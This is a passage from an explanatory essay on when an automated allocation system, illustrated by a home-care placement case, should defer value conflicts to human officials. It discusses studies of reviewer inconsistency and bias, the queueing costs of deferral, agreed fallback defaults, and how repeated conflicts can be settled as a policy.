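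Designers can't solve this by making the system unsure of everything. In the game, a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants has a stronger incentive to wait but produces less value, and it loses more value when it has more actions to choose from. A programme would have a similar problem if it added weightings to W that nobody finds plausible.

The argument also assumes that the human has a preference to act on. If A and B are incommensurable, neither choice is correct and p has no meaning. The game then gives no reason to ask the official, so the case for asking must rest on authority or accountability.

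### How well reviewers choose

Several recent experiments suggest that many reviewers would struggle to be right 79 per cent of the time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed on up to eight features, including years on the waiting list, expected years of life gained and number of dependent children. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session, including six that came back twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same pair changed 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair.

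The answers were most stable when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less stable when the features were evenly divided, which is when a system using a value-disagreement rule would be most likely to ask a human. Suppose an official departs from their usual answer in a fifth of cases like A and B. Even if the usual answer is always right, the official is right only 80 per cent of the time. If the lapses are independent, two identical cases on different days get different answers 32 per cent of the time. The participants were members of the public judging hypothetical cases, and trained officials may be more consistent.

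People sometimes change their answers for good reason. Some participants gradually came to rely on fewer features. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show which.

Reviewers also bring preferences that may not suit the programme. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. According to their conference summary, the professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether the system was discriminatory or fair. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that when the professionals ignored the advice, they did so in line with their own discriminatory preferences, such as a belief that people of some nationalities are more reliable. These reviewers added a weighting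 of their own, which no public body would have approved, instead of correcting the system's.

Other evidence is more favourable. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) analyses recruiting data in which AI recommendations scored at most 0.699 on a measure of gender fairness on their own, and 0.791 after recruiters had chosen among them. People also do not always follow AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants talked to an AI or a human adviser about how to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity, and neither kind of advice changed how much they gave.

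The deferral rule can affect the reviewer's judgment. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) had 226 people classify 150 images of galaxies that an algorithm had deferred. When most of the images belonged to one class, participants made more mistakes on that class. They probably began to doubt correct answers because a long run of identical ones looked wrong. An official who has chosen need over benefit nine times in a row might similarly feel drawn to choose benefit the tenth time for balance, which would be unfair to the tenth applicant.

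### Settling a question or adding another weighting

If an official picks A but had no authority to set the trade-off, or would have picked B on another day, the programme has paid for a review that replaces its disagreement among weightings with another arbitrary weighting.

To tell the difference, the programme can ask officials to record a reason that would apply to other people, such as "A's need comes first because the programme exists to prevent neglect", and check whether they act on it next time. It can also put a few old cases back into the queue with the details disguised. If an official's new answers match their earlier ones only about as often as chance would predict, tossing a coin would save the official's time and be more honest about how the choice is made.

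Different decisions can also contradict each other. By choosing A over B, an official implies that

0.4w₁ ≥ 0.4w₂ + 0.1w₃

so the weight on need must be at least as large as the weight on benefit. Suppose the same official later compares two people who have waited equally long. One leads by 0.5 on need and the other by 0.3 on benefit, and the official chooses the second. That implies 0.3w₂ ≥ 0.5w₁, so benefit must have at least 1.67 times the weight of need. No weighting satisfies both conditions. The official may have known something that the scores left out, in which case the file should include it. Otherwise, one of the two applicants has a fair complaint.

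An official who always favours benefit would pass all of these consistency checks while imposing a private view on a whole district. The programme needs to know that the official's answers are stable and that someone with the authority to approve the principle behind them has done so.

### Delay and queues

Even a perfect reviewer has a limited number of hours. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) states the basic constraint: the number of incoming cases multiplied by the deferral rate must stay below the number that reviewers can handle. Waiting times become a problem well before that limit. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue &amp; AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait before a review begins:

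wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + v²) / 2 × m

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's working time spent on reviews, m is the average length of a review, and v is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. Suppose a programme makes 100 decisions a week and has one reviewer, who works 40 hours a week and takes two hours per review on average. If v is 1, the waits are as follows.

| Share of decisions deferred | Official's time in use | Average wait, in working hours |
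|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 2 |
| 16% | 80% | 8 |
| 19% | 95% | 38 |
| 20% or more | 100% or more | grows without limit |

Raising the share of decisions deferred from 16 to 19 per cent adds only three cases a week but makes the average wait almost five times as long. A district that deferred 60 per cent of its decisions would need at least four officials. Congestion also reduces the quality of reviews. Bartolucci and Vivo show that when a queue is long, it is rational for reviewers to check fewer cases and spend less time on each, because every extra minute delays everyone still waiting.

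Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, build the queue into the deferral rule. Their system passes on a language model's answer if

cost of an error × chance of an error > M(b)

where M(b) is the cost of the review plus the future delay that one more case would cause when b cases are already waiting. As the backlog grows, the system defers only the cases where the model is more likely to be wrong. In tests on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts could clear each case before the next one arrived, but was essential when they couldn't.

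The home-care system could use B's possible loss of 0.09 in place of the expected cost of an error. Suppose a review costs 0.02, each waiting case costs 0.002 a day, and the official has a 50 per cent chance of finishing a case on any day. If b cases are already waiting, adding another costs an extra 0.002 × (b + 1) / 0.5. With an empty queue, asking the official costs 0.024 in total, which is less than 0.09, so the system asks. With 19 cases waiting, asking costs 0.10, so the system gives the place to B.

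This saves time, but A's chance of a hearing then depends on how many other files the official has. Saketos and colleagues also assume that the experts are always right, which makes sense for exam questions. When officials disagree about values, a review is worth less than the formula implies, and the system should defer less often.

### When nobody can review

Some systems cannot use the queue because no reviewer could answer in time. A car that asked its driver about every hard choice would be dangerous, and Wang thinks the same is probably true of algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses. These systems need a fallback for when the weightings disagree and no human is available.

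One possibility is a default that people have agreed on beforehand. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman (2025) consider a care robot that has to give medication, where respecting a person's autonomy can conflict with preventing harm. The designers consult stakeholders and write rules with exceptions, which can depend on how urgent the medication is. A rule might require the robot to accept a refusal of a vitamin tablet but to call for help if someone refuses a heart drug. Such a default covers only the conflicts the designers anticipated.

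A cautious or reversible action is more useful when the conflict is new. A car can often slow down, and a care robot can offer the tablet again in ten minutes. The home-care programme could keep the place open for two days while it looks for an official, but both applicants would go without care in the meantime. A trial placement is also less reversible than it looks, because once a carer has visited B every morning for a month, giving the place to A means taking care away from someone who depends on it.

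In *Designing for Disagreement*, Ng (2026) proposes a bounded menu of priorities for robots that help the public. The organisation that runs the robot approves a few modes, such as "urgent needs first" or "first come, first served", and rules out discriminatory ones. Staff choose a mode for each shift, and the robot tells people which one is in force. In Ng's example, a guide robot in a station makes a tourist wait while it helps someone distressed about a lost wallet. The tourist can challenge that decision and ask for a member of staff, but can't change the mode.

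The menu keeps the choice of values with people, even though nobody reviews each case. It also avoids leaving the choice to whoever is standing in front of the robot, who could pressure others or choose the mode that suits them. Ng has not tested the design, and warns that some people may find it harder than others to make a challenge. The menu also suits small stakes better than large ones. If a home-care programme put need first in spring and benefit first in summer, A's chances would depend on the month in which a place came up. A single published default would be fairer for a decision that serious.

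### Turning repeated cases into a policy

If the system keeps deferring for the same reason, the programme should settle the question once rather than case by case. If officials spend two hours on each of fifty conflicts between need and benefit, that takes 100 hours a year. With about the same number of hours in total, seven people could meet for two days and decide how to weigh the two criteria for everyone.

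The programme can use past cases to prepare for that meeting. For each case, it should have the weights at which the verdict flipped, the official's choice and the reason for it. If officials nearly always chose the applicant with greater need when the flip point was near that of A and B, the group could consider making that practice a formal rule. If their choices were split, the group would see that applicants had been getting different answers to the same question. The group shouldn't simply adopt the majority's choice, because the officials may have shared a bias or copied one another.

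The group should return a narrower W rather than a list of winners. If it decides that need counts at least 1.25 times as much as benefit, and benefit at least as much as waiting time, the system gives the place to A without asking and makes the same choice for the next pair of people with the same scores. It still defers when the remaining weightings disagree, for example over how far above 1.25 the ratio of need to benefit should be.

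Some cases should stay with individual reviewers however often they come up. If officials often resolve the conflict by talking to the families or finding another arrangement, a fixed trade-off would lose those solutions. It might be better to have someone contact the families before the system compares the applicants. If the choice concerns only one person's life, such as whether to accept a riskier treatment, a hundred earlier patients' answers don't settle what the next patient should choose.

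After the policy takes effect, officials need a way to depart from it when a case has a feature that the criteria miss. They should record that feature and treat later applicants who share it the same way. When the same exception keeps coming up, the group should meet again to add a criterion or change the weights. It should also decide in advance what happens to people who lost under the old rule. For instance, the programme could reassess those who are still waiting.
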